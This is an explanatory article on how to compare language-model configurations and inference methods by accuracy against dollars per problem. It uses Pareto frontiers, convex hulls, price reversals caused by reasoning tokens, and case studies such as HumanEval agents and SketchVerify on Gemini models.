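# Accuracy against cost across AI models and inference methods: when to spend more on a small model and when to upgrade

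## What is being compared, and when does one option beat another outright?

A cost-accuracy comparison evaluates each way of getting answers from a language model on how many problems it gets right and how much money each problem costs. Someone who finds a cheap model too error-prone can either pay for a larger one or keep the cheap model and use more computation on each answer, for instance by asking it the same question twenty times and taking the most common reply. Both cost more, and either may raise accuracy. The usual way to compare them is to plot every option on a chart of accuracy against cost and discard any that is both less accurate and more expensive than another.

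### Tokens, prices and tiers

A large language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short run of characters, often a word or part of one. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough figure of four characters of English per token, or about 75 words per 100 tokens. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens given all the text so far (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*). The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

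Providers set prices per million tokens, with a higher price for output (the text the model generates) than for input (the text a user sends). Many current models also generate hidden working, called reasoning tokens, before the visible answer. Providers bill these tokens as output, so even a one-line answer can be expensive.

A model family is one developer's line of related models, and a tier is a size and price level within it. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed four current tiers of its Claude models: Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10, Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, and Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40. OpenAI's enterprise rates for GPT-6 ran from $0.10 and $0.50 for Luna, through $2 and $10 for Sol, to $10 and $50 for Astra. Prices in Google's Gemini family were closer together. In May 2026 Google charged $0.25 and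 $1.50 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, $0.50 and $3 for Gemini 3 Flash, and $2 and $12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The price gap between tiers determines how many attempts by a small model cost as much as one attempt by a large model. At equal token counts, one attempt by Fable 5.2 costs as much as 80 by Haiku 5.5, whereas one attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro costs as much as only eight by Flash-Lite. Token counts are seldom equal, though. OpenAI warns that a lower price per token need not mean a lower total cost, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens and generate different amounts of output and reasoning. Comparisons therefore use the cost per problem, which is the average total charge in dollars for all the model calls a problem needs, including calls that produce wrong answers and calls that choose among answers.

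### Ways of using a fixed model

An inference method is a procedure for getting an answer out of a model without changing the model itself. The simplest is a single attempt, where the model's first answer is final. Papers often call this "greedy", after the rule of always choosing the most probable next token. An attempt can be long. On SWE-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) in which models fix bugs in real software, one attempt covers the whole back-and-forth between the model and its editing tools.

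The software can also pick each token at random, in line with the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary, and at zero the choice is greedy. Flat sampling means drawing N answers to the same prompt in this way, each independent of the others, with no instruction to try different approaches. Because the user needs only one answer, flat sampling requires a selector, a rule that picks which answer to submit.

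Majority voting is the simplest selector. If five samples end in 18, 18, 26, 18 and 24, the user submits 18. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for sampled reasoning, on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree in their final answer more than faulty ones do. With 40 samples per problem from PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but awkward for essays or programs. *Sketch-and-Verify* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) handles programs by running every candidate on 50 inputs, grouping those whose outputs match, and taking a program from the largest group.

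When a task comes with a check, the selector can apply it. For code, the check can be a set of unit tests, which compare a program's output with the expected output, and a user can keep sampling until a program passes them. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) used unit tests this way for code, and for formal mathematics it used a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a proof. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out that a proof checker never passes a wrong proof, while a thin set of unit tests passes some wrong programs.

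When a task has no tests and no answers that can be tallied, the user can ask a model to score the candidates. The results depend heavily on how the model is asked. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge model chose among four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its choices achieved 21% of the gain over random picking that a perfect selector would have achieved, partly because its coarse scores left two thirds of the pairs tied. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised that share from 21% to 61%.

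When a model samples several answers to each problem and a selector submits one, accuracy is the product of coverage and conversion. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct. Conversion is the share of those covered problems for which the selector submits a correct answer. If ten samples per problem cover 80 problems out of 100 and the selector picks correctly on 60 of those 80, coverage is 80%, conversion is 75% and accuracy is 60%. Drawing more samples can raise coverage, but it does not help a selector that cannot recognise a correct answer.

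The common term "best-of-N" can refer to different selectors. In *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025), it means submitting the answer that scores highest on a reward model, a network trained to rate answers. Jiang and colleagues use it to mean submitting the first program that runs without crashing, which is a far weaker rule.

Sampling many answers and choosing one is a parallel method, since the samples can run at the same time. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), following an earlier survey, contrasts parallel methods with sequential ones, which build on earlier output. In revision, the simplest sequential method, the model receives its own draft, perhaps with criticism or an error message, and writes a new version. Each round has to wait for the previous one, and the user pays again for the draft as input. The two approaches can be combined by sampling several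 drafts, revising each and then voting.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much hidden reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models lists levels from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them, and reports that a problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The price per token is the same at every level, so the cost per problem changes with the number of tokens.

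### Dominated configurations and the Pareto frontier

A configuration is one model together with one inference method and its settings. Haiku 5.5 with a single attempt is one configuration, Haiku 5.5 with a majority vote over ten samples is another, and a vote over twenty samples is a third. Zellinger and Thomson also count the prompt's wording as a setting. Each configuration has one accuracy and one cost per problem on a given benchmark, so it appears as one point on the chart, and a single model can have dozens of points.

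One configuration dominates another if it is at least as accurate, costs no more, and is either more accurate or cheaper. A user who cares only about accuracy and cost has no reason to pick a dominated configuration. The Pareto frontier is the set of tested configurations that no other tested configuration dominates.

The following five configurations are invented. They use three tiers of an imaginary family, and every attempt by a given model costs the same.

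| Configuration | Accuracy | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| A: Small, single attempt | 60% | $0.001 |
| B: Small, majority vote over 10 samples | 70% | $0.010 |
| C: Medium, single attempt | 78% | $0.006 |
| D: Medium, majority vote over 5 samples | 85% | $0.030 |
| E: Large, single attempt | 85% | $0.040 |

To find the dominated options by hand, you can sort the list by cost, which gives A, C, B, D, E, and go down it while keeping track of the best accuracy so far. A is the cheapest, so nothing dominates it. C costs more than A but raises the best accuracy to 78%, so it stays. B costs more than C and is only 70% accurate, so C dominates it. D raises the best accuracy to 85%, so it stays. E is as accurate as D but costs a cent more, so D dominates it. An option that ties on one measure is still dominated if it is worse on the other. The frontier consists of A, C and D.

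A stays on the frontier although it fails on four problems in ten. Being undominated means only that no tested option is better in one respect without being worse in the other, so a user who can't tolerate many mistakes should still avoid A. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), which compares small models on cost and precision, uses the frontier to remove bad options and leaves the choice among the rest to the user's preferences. In its tests on GSM8K, Qwen2.5 was undominated although it was neither the most precise model nor the cheapest, like C in the invented table.

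The frontier also depends on what the tester included. Strike C from the table and B returns to the frontier, with its accuracy and cost unchanged. A chart that shows only one model's configurations can therefore make a method look efficient when a model missing from the chart would dominate it. (A user can reach points between the listed ones as well, by sending a random share of the problems to one configuration and the rest to another.)

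### Improving a model and replacing an upgrade

A claim that a method "beats" something on a chart of accuracy against cost can mean either that the method improves the model it runs on or that it makes a small model competitive with a larger one. Researchers can test the first claim by comparing the small model with and without the method. A stricter test compares the method with flat sampling on the same model at the same cost. Testing the second claim requires comparing the improved small model with the larger model on both accuracy and cost.

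In the invented table, voting lifts Small from 60% to 70% and adds $0.009 to the cost. One attempt by Medium costs $0.006 and is right on 78% of problems, so a user who is free to move to Medium would pay more for worse answers by voting with Small. A user who must stay with Small may well find the ten points worth the extra money. Jiang and colleagues name response time, deployment and budget as reasons for having to stay.

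A method complements upgrading if it improves a model that the user has to keep. It replaces upgrading only if no larger model dominates the small model with the method. Voting on Small complements upgrading but doesn't replace it, while voting on Medium does both, since D matches the accuracy of Large for three quarters of the price. The results differ because of how much accuracy the next tier adds and how much more it costs.

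A small model can replace a larger one without matching its accuracy. Suppose three samples had been enough to bring Small to 70%. B would then cost $0.003, half as much as C, so C would no longer dominate it. Someone willing to accept more errors for a lower bill could reasonably choose Small with voting.

In the 2022 results of Wang and colleagues, voting clearly improved a smaller model, but a larger model without voting was still more accurate. On GSM8K, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's LaMDA-137B from 17.1% to 27.7%, while one greedy attempt by PaLM-540B scored 56.5%. The numbers in the names are billions of parameters, the adjustable values in a network, and the computation per token grows roughly in proportion to them. If the answers were of similar length, LaMDA's 40 attempts therefore took about ten times the computation of PaLM's single attempt and reached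 about half the accuracy. Wang and colleagues were testing whether voting improves a model, and their evidence that it does is strong, because accuracy rose for every model they tried.

Stroebl and colleagues found that for some pairs of models, the weaker one can't match the stronger one at any budget. When imperfect tests pick the answer, some wrong programs pass, and a weak model's passing programs can be wrong so often that a single attempt by a strong model is more accurate than any number of attempts by the weak one. Jiang and colleagues likewise call their sampling method for a small Gemini model "a complement to, not a substitute for, model upgrading". In other cases, though, extra attempts can replace an upgrade. With the same editing tools and at 2024 prices, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts by a cheap DeepSeek model solved more SWE-bench problems than one attempt by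 GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the cost of either.

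## How is accuracy plotted against dollars per problem?

A configuration's accuracy comes from an ordinary benchmark run. Calculating its cost takes more care, because providers charge different prices for different kinds of token and one answer may require many model calls.

### Adding up the cost

For each call, the tester multiplies three token counts by their prices:

cost of a call = (uncached input × input price) + (cached input × cached-input price) + (output × output price)

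Providers charge less for cached input, which is text they have already processed at the start of a recent prompt. OpenAI also charges for writing text into the cache, which adds a fourth term to the cost calculation for its models. The cost per problem is the total cost of all calls divided by the number of problems.

Output tokens include the hidden reasoning. Under the billing rule in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 3,000 tokens of reasoning followed by a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 output tokens.

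Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens for fresh input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. A user samples five answers to a 1,000-token question, then asks the same model to judge them. The question costs $0.002 to process in the first call and $0.0002 in each of the next four, which read it from the cache. Each answer uses 3,300 output tokens, including 3,000 of hidden reasoning, and costs $0.033, so the five answers cost about $0.168 with input included. Judging them takes 2,500 fresh input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which adds $0.015. The total is about $0.183, of which $0.15 is for the hidden reasoning in the five answers.

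Testers also have to check what each provider's token counts include. OpenAI includes cached tokens in its input total, so a tester has to separate them before applying prices. Some interfaces leave reasoning tokens out of the output count. In *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a developer posted a response from Gemini 2.5 Flash with 15 prompt tokens, 18 completion tokens and a total of 175. The other 142 tokens appear only in the total, so a tester who priced only the 18 completion tokens as output would miss most of the bill.

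The total cost includes calls that returned wrong answers. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, sorted every call into correct, wrong, two kinds of missing answer, and provider failure, and counted the cost of wrong and missing answers because the buyer had paid for them. Moon then checked the totals against the change in the account balance. The chart uses the mean cost because a median would hide expensive calls that the user still has to pay for. On 30 competition mathematics problems, for example, Claude Fable 5 had a median cost of $0.105 per call but a mean of $0.216, and the most expensive call cost $1.99, almost a third of the total.

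Caching can change which model is cheaper to use. *TurnCost* (2026) considers a coding agent, a program in which a model works through a task over many turns and rereads the conversation at each one. Handing some turns to a weaker model at 20% of the strong model's list price doubles the cost of reading the conversation if the strong model can reread its cached copy at a tenth of its own input price. The weaker model has no cached copy and must read the conversation at its full input price. To account for caching, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports two costs for Claude Sonnet 5, one at list prices without caching discounts and one from the real bill. The first allows a like-for-like comparison with open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), which the researchers ran on their own hardware and priced at their developers' list rates.

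### From costs to a frontier: the HumanEval comparison

Much of the current practice follows *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024), which argued that evaluations of AI agents must control for cost because anyone can raise accuracy by calling a model repeatedly. The accuracy of AlphaCode, DeepMind's program-writing system, rose from almost 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Readers therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether an agent scored higher because of a better design or a larger budget.

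They tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, using a version that supplies example tests with every problem. Three published agents had reported high scores there. LDB runs the generated program and debugs it when it fails, Reflexion generates a commentary on what went wrong before the next try, and LATS searches through alternative solutions. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with single attempts and with three much simpler baselines:

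- **Retry** calls GPT-4 up to five times at temperature zero and stops when a program passes the example tests. Repeating the call can help because the output varies slightly even at zero.
- **Warming** does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5, which makes the later attempts more varied.
- **Escalation** starts with the small model Llama-3 8B and moves to GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and finally GPT-4, each time only if the program fails the example tests.

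They ran every configuration five times at April 2024 prices and averaged the results. The table divides their total costs by 164 and leaves out three agent variants, all dominated by other configurations.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Cost per problem | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, single attempt | 73.9% | $0.0003 | yes |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.0016 | yes |
| LDB with GPT-3.5 | 80.2% | $0.0038 | no |
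| GPT-4, single attempt | 89.6% | $0.0118 | yes |
| LDB, GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 debugging | 91.0% | $0.0134 | yes |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $0.0149 | yes |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $0.0153 | no |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $0.0238 | no |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $0.0388 | yes |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $0.82 | no |

The rows are sorted from cheapest to most expensive, with the more accurate configuration first when two cost the same. The last column is filled in by going down the table, as before, and marking each configuration that is more accurate than all those above it. One pass is enough, because anything that could dominate a configuration comes before it in the table.

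Warming was cheaper and more accurate than Reflexion and LATS, and LATS cost about 55 times as much. LDB with GPT-4 is on the frontier because it scored 0.1 percentage points higher than warming, at 2.6 times the cost. Single runs of warming ranged from 92.1% to 93.9%, so this lead is weak evidence that LDB is more accurate. Kapoor and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between warming and the best agent.

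The experiment is strong evidence that plain retrying could produce the gains credited to these agents. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, because HumanEval's problems are easy and every baseline could use example tests that many real tasks lack. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that planning and debugging may help on harder work such as SWE-bench. The frontier also shifted with the model version. When they repeated the test with GPT models from June 2023, escalation scored 87.6% at about $0.0026 per problem and so dominated a single attempt by GPT-4, which scored 86.5% at $0.018. Escalation had not dominated the single attempt with the newer models.

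The highest cost in the table is almost 2,700 times the lowest. On a linear axis, every configuration except LATS would fall in the leftmost twentieth of the chart. Such charts therefore often use a logarithmic cost axis, on which each tenfold increase takes up the same width. The drawback is that a doubling in cost looks the same whether it adds a tenth of a cent or a dollar. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of AI agents on 690 office tasks, uses a logarithmic axis and calculates cost per task by dividing the total spend by 690.

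The same algorithm works for measures other than accuracy. Game Arena is a leaderboard on which models play ten games and receive Elo ratings, which are computed from wins and losses. In the November 2026 results in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, only three of the eleven highest-rated models were on the frontier: GPT-6.1 Sol at 2.4 cents per turn, Gemini 4 Argon at 7.2 cents and Gemini 4 Carbon at 27.7 cents. Claude Fable 5.2 had the third-highest rating but was off the frontier, because Argon was rated five points higher and cost 55% as much.

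### Mixing two configurations

A user is not limited to the configurations that a tester ran. Sending each problem at random to configuration A with probability *p*, and otherwise to B, gives these averages over many problems:

accuracy = *p* × accuracy of A + (1 − *p*) × accuracy of B

cost = *p* × cost of A + (1 − *p*) × cost of B

As *p* goes from 0 to 1, the result moves along the straight line from B to A, so any point on that line is achievable. A configuration below the line is therefore a poor choice, even if no single configuration dominates it.

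A single attempt by GPT-4 on HumanEval is such a case. It costs $0.0118 per problem and gets 89.6% right. Sending 76% of problems to warming and 24% to escalation costs the same and gets 91.2% right. Sending 56% to warming and the rest to escalation matches GPT-4's accuracy for $0.0091, a saving of 23%. Kapoor and colleagues therefore leave the single attempt off their frontier.

Once mixing is allowed, the boundary is the upper edge of the convex hull, the shape of a string stretched tight over the points from above. To find it, a tester can compute how much accuracy each step along the frontier adds per extra cent. On the hull, this rate falls with each step. The gain is 4.5 points per extra cent from escalation to a single attempt by GPT-4, but 11 points per extra cent from that attempt to warming. The rise shows that GPT-4 lies below the line between its neighbours, so the tester removes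 it and checks again. On HumanEval, the hull consists of GPT-3.5, escalation, warming and LDB with GPT-4.

The tester has to draw these lines on a linear dollar axis. On a logarithmic axis, a mix follows a curve below the straight line between its endpoints, so a straight line would overstate the accuracy that mixing can achieve. For example, half escalation and half warming costs $0.0083, which is nearly three quarters of the way between the two costs on a logarithmic axis, but its accuracy is only halfway between the two accuracies.

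How much a user loses by ignoring points below the hull depends on the data. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026) assigns models to the different roles in a workflow and compares the full frontier with the corners of the hull, which are the points that are best for some fixed exchange rate between quality and cost. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, only six of the 15 frontier points were corners. Keeping only the corners preserved more than 99.9% of the area under the frontier on all eight benchmarks in the study, including HotpotQA. The hull is usually a good summary for a user with many problems, but it is less useful to someone who has a single problem or needs every answer to come from the same process.

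Random mixing is also a baseline for methods that combine two models, since it picks a model without looking at the problem. Mixing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at random to match the cost of escalation would solve about 76% of HumanEval problems. Escalation solved 85%, because it used more expensive models only after a cheaper model's code had failed the tests, though it could also use the two Llama models.

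### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) extended the HumanEval study's method from one benchmark to nine, covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. They ran nine models through 21,730 rollouts, each a single attempt by an agent at one task, for about $40,000. Prices ranged from $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash to $15 and $75 for Claude Opus 4.1. Some models ran at two levels of reasoning effort.

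The leaderboard also varies the scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and control logic around the model. Each configuration is therefore a model with a scaffold, and the scaffold can greatly affect cost. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 for the whole benchmark and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, though their accuracies differed by two percentage points.

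For each benchmark, the leaderboard draws the convex hull with the origin included, because a user can always leave a problem unanswered, for zero accuracy at zero cost. This can push cheap, weak models off the boundary. Suppose one model gets 20% right for $0.01 per problem and another gets 60% right for $0.02. Sending half the problems to the second model and skipping the rest gets 30% right for an average of $0.01 per problem, so the first model is no longer on the boundary. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's boundary.

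All runs go through one shared program that records every call, its tokens and its price. This removes many differences between research groups, but some errors remain. The program overstated the cost of SWE-Agent, a scaffold that edits software, by charging cached tokens at full price. An agent that hits a provider's request limit and fails silently is marked wrong, even though the model never had a chance to respond. Most configurations ran only once because of the expense. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) estimates that running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of about $800. Few repeats and small benchmarks leave much of the ranking uncertain. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan, 2026) found that the data could not statistically resolve 27 of 35 steps along the frontiers of seven benchmarks.

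Princeton University's *HAL* website, which hosts the leaderboard, now lists 26,597 rollouts, but its team has paused adding new models. Other leaderboards have adopted the approach. Arena's *agent categories and cost* describes a ranking with a Pareto view. The ranking's main cost measure is the price per task, based on tasks that people completed in real sessions.

### Why list prices cannot replace measured costs

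Putting price per token on the horizontal axis would be much easier than calculating dollars per problem, but it would sometimes rank models in the wrong order. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 11,872 questions from nine benchmarks and compared what each model cost with its list price, defined as the sum of its input and output prices per million tokens. They compared all 28 pairs of models on each benchmark, and in 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run.

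A revised version from May 2026 covers 12 tasks, including some in which models act as agents. Chen and colleagues found reversals in 32% of its 336 comparisons.

The cause is mostly the amount of hidden reasoning. On one competition problem about a lottery, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both reached the right answer by similar methods, with visible answers of 562 and 586 tokens. But GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. GPT-5.2's output, including reasoning, cost about $0.014 at $14 per million tokens, while Gemini's cost about $0.037 even at $3 per million. Across all nine benchmarks, Gemini 3 Flash generated 208 million reasoning tokens, compared with 24 million for Claude Opus 4.6.

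To check that reasoning tokens caused the reversals, Chen and colleagues set the price of those tokens to zero and ranked the models again. The average number of reversals per benchmark fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28. This is convincing for single questions, since nothing else in the calculation had changed. For agents, the revised version adds that the number of turns also matters, because one model may take ten times as many turns as another on the same task, and each turn brings a new charge for reading the conversation. *TurnCost* found the same pattern in 600 coding runs, where the median number of turns rose from 36 to 168 as the median cost per run rose from $0.138 to $0.978.

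The largest reversal in the study is a factor of 28. On MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash cost $219 and Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $7.84, although Haiku has the higher list price. But Haiku was the only model that ran without extended reasoning. Among models that all reasoned, the largest gap that Chen and colleagues highlight is a factor of 6.2, between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 on the same benchmark. Comparing Haiku with models that reason at length also raises the overall reversal rate. According to the study's cost figures, Haiku was involved in 25 of the 55 reversals in the first version. Reversals are still common without it, occurring in 30 of the remaining 189 comparisons, or about 16%.

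A buyer also can't work out the cost from one trial question. When Chen and colleagues ran the same competition problems six times on each of three models, the most expensive run used up to 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens as the cheapest run of the same problem. The chart uses an average over many problems because it is far more stable.

Even a measured cost applies only to the way the benchmark uses the model. NovelQA, an example from Kapoor and colleagues, puts all its questions about a novel into one prompt, so the user pays to process the book once. On this benchmark, GPT-4 cost $99.80 with the full text and $52.80 with a search tool that supplied only the relevant passages, at almost the same accuracy. But real readers ask one question at a time, and processing the whole novel for each question would raise the full-text cost to about $2,590 and make the search tool more than 20 times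 cheaper by comparison.

Some methods also cost money to set up. In another experiment, Kapoor and colleagues spent a few dollars searching for shorter prompts that would preserve accuracy. With GPT-3.5, the new prompts cut the cost per question by 53%, and the search paid for itself after 1,275 questions. Charts of cost per problem usually leave out this setup cost, which is reasonable for a service that answers millions of questions but not for a job of a few hundred.

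### Other measures of cost

Researchers sometimes put tokens, seconds or computation on the horizontal axis. The choice can change which configurations are on the frontier. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports dollars, tokens and time for seven models, along with the share of tasks that each solved in all three of its trials. Four of the seven are on the frontier for dollars:

| Model | Solved 3 out of 3 | Dollars per attempt | Tokens per attempt | Seconds per attempt |
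|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | $0.05 | 82,000 | 67 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 57.1% | $0.11 | 89,000 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.3% | $0.47 | 142,000 | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.8% | $0.63 | 114,000 | 189 |

If cost is measured in tokens instead of dollars, Sonnet is no longer on the Pareto frontier, because Opus solved more tasks with fewer tokens. If cost is measured in seconds, Sonnet is on the frontier again, but GLM 5 Turbo displaces Gemini 3 Flash because it was faster and more reliable.

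Token counts make expensive models look cheaper than they are because they ignore differences in price per token. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), a large model cost $0.035 to $0.041 per task. At the small model's price per token, it would have cost $0.0062 to $0.0071, about the same as the small model. Token counts can also mislead when they leave out cached text. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) found that the coding agent Codex used more fresh tokens than Claude Code but cost less, because most of Claude Code's bill came from reading its cache. The number of calls is an even cruder measure. According to *Value-Conditioned Proposal Acquisition for Test-Time Reasoning* (2026), methods that check their answers heavily may make few calls to generate answers but use many tokens on long prompts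 and repeated text.

FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, are useful for comparing methods scientifically because they don't change when a provider cuts its prices, as OpenAI did by 80% for o3. But buyers pay in dollars, and prices don't always track FLOPs. Kapoor and colleagues point out that in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although the two models use about the same number of parameters per token. They recommend measuring cost in dollars for buyers and also publishing token counts, so that anyone can recalculate the chart when prices change.

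Parallel methods have lower latency, the time a user waits for an answer, than sequential ones. Ten samples and ten rounds of revision may cost a similar amount, but the revisions can take ten times as long. Latency is also harder to measure than cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard recorded it, but Kapoor and colleagues consider the figures unreliable because running hundreds of tasks at once caused delays that an ordinary user would not face.

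## Did a better sampling method let a small Gemini model replace a larger one?

SketchVerify, the sampling method that Jiang and colleagues published in May 2026, did not let Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Lite) replace Gemini 3 Flash, the next tier up. The method helped Lite solve most of a set of problems it had failed to solve before, but Jiang and colleagues report that a single attempt by Flash solved more of them for less money. Some of their other claims don't match their own figures, and they priced the models far below Google's list prices, at which upgrading looks even better.

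### How SketchVerify works

Under flat sampling, a model that favours one approach to a programming problem tends to repeat it with different variable names. If the approach is wrong, a hundred samples may not contain one correct program. SketchVerify makes the model choose several approaches before it writes any code.

The idea of a sketch is older than language models. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, describes a partial program in which a programmer fixes the strategy and leaves the low-level details to an automated procedure. In SketchVerify, the language model does both jobs:

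1. **Name K strategies.** The prompt asks for K fundamentally different algorithms and requests only their names, such as "hash map lookup".
2. **Sketch each one.** For each name, the model writes a Python program with its structure complete but with four to eight expressions replaced by question marks.
3. **Fill each sketch M times.** The model replaces the question marks at temperature 0.8, which gives K × M complete programs. Every third time, it sees the previous version and has to produce a different one.
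4. **Run the programs and pick one.** The model generates 50 test inputs. The software then applies the voting method described earlier and returns the shortest program from the largest group that behaved alike.

Suppose the problem is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The model might name three strategies: a hash table, sorting the list and closing in from both ends, and checking every pair. A sketch of the first could look like this:

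```python
def two_sum(nums, target):
    seen = {}
    for i, x in enumerate(nums):
        if ??:
            return ??
        seen[??] = ??
```

With K = 3 and M = 5, the model would fill this sketch and the two others five times each, for 15 programs in all. (Below, "3 × 5" means three sketches filled five times each.)

Like any majority vote, this selector can choose a wrong program if many candidates share the same bug. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026), a companion paper, tested it on flat samples. The selector treats a crash as one more kind of behaviour, and with 50 samples from Lite it scored 92.1% on a coding benchmark. A stricter rule, which discarded any program that crashed on any generated input, scored 51.8%. That rule can discard correct programs, because some generated inputs fall outside what the problem allows and a correct program may crash on them.

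Sketching uses more tokens than drawing the same number of flat samples. The 10 × 10 version uses about 86,000 tokens, compared with about 60,000 for 100 flat samples. It makes one call to name strategies, ten to write sketches and 100 to fill them in. Naming and sketching account for 7% of the 86,000 tokens. Most of the difference comes from the filling prompts, which are longer because each contains a sketch.

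### The test on 19 hard problems

Jiang and colleagues used HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests, so fewer wrong programs pass. They ran Lite, Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all at low reasoning effort.

Lite solved 85.4% of the problems in a single attempt, which left little room for improvement. The main cost comparison therefore covers 19 problems that Lite failed on that attempt, a choice that favours any method that gets another try. Jiang and colleagues calculated the costs in the table.

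| Model | Inference method | Solved out of 19 | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Single attempt | 3 | $0.000023 |
| Lite | Sketching, 1 × 1 | 9 | $0.00013 |
| Lite | 10 flat samples | 5 | $0.00023 |
| Lite | Sketching, 2 × 5 | 11 | $0.00038 |
| Lite | 50 flat samples | 9 | $0.0011 |
| Lite | Sketching, 5 × 10 | 12 | $0.0015 |
| Lite | 100 flat samples | 10 | $0.0023 |
| Lite | 100 flat samples, row labelled as voting | 13 | $0.0023 |
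| Lite | Sketching, 10 × 10 | 15 | $0.0028 |
| Flash | Single attempt | 17 | $0.00011 |
| Flash | 100 flat samples with voting | 16 | $0.012 |
| Flash | Sketching, 10 × 10 | 14 | $0.014 |
| Pro | Single attempt | 17 | $0.0019 |
| Pro | Sketching, 10 × 10 | 16 | $0.23 |

In the first row, Lite solved three problems with a single attempt, even though it had supposedly failed them with a single attempt. Jiang and colleagues probably chose the problems from one run and scored them with another, in which some answers were different.

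Sketching looks good in these results for someone using only Lite. The 2 × 5 version solved 11 problems, while the same number of flat samples solved 5. Fifty flat samples solved only 9 and cost about three times as much as the 2 × 5 version.

A single attempt by Flash solved 17 problems for $0.00011, which is less than even the smallest sketching configuration on Lite cost. No method on any model solved the other two problems, so all four sketching configurations on Lite cost more than Flash without solving more problems. The accuracy-cost frontier across all three models has two points, the single attempts by Lite and Flash.

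Jiang and colleagues similarly claim that Pro's single attempt "dominates every Lite-with-sketch configuration on both axes", but their table shows that, at these prices, it dominates only the 10 × 10 version. The other three sketching configurations were less accurate than Pro but cost less than its $0.0019. The paper's abstract compares Pro only with the 10 × 10 version, and that claim is correct. The abstract omits the comparison with Flash, which is far more damaging to the case for sketching as a replacement for an upgrade.

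Flash's advantage doesn't depend on how the 19 problems were chosen. On all of HumanEval+, Flash solved 96.3% of the problems with one attempt at each. The best result with Lite was 92.7%, from voting over 100 flat samples, which cost about 20 times as much. The gap was similar in the companion paper's results on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python problems. Flash solved 95.2% with one attempt at each, and the best result from voting over 50 Lite samples was 92.1%.

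A better selector would not have closed the gap either. In the companion paper's run on HumanEval+, at least one of 50 Lite samples at the low setting was correct for 93.9% of the problems. That is the most a perfect selector could have scored, and Flash scored 95.7% in one attempt.

Sketching therefore complements an upgrade but doesn't replace it. It may still help someone who has to stay with Lite, depending on the reason. It is poorly suited to someone who needs fast responses, one of the reasons Jiang and colleagues give. Their companion paper reports 90 to 700 seconds of model time per problem for 50 flat samples, plus 10 to 30 seconds to run the programs. Calls can run in parallel, but sketching adds two rounds that have to finish before the filling can start.

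### How much did sketching add to ordinary voting?

In the main comparison within Lite, sketching solved 15 problems and flat sampling solved 10, with 100 candidates each. But the table has a second row for 100 flat samples, labelled as voting, with 13 problems solved. Sketching solved only two more than that, a difference well within chance for a set of 19.

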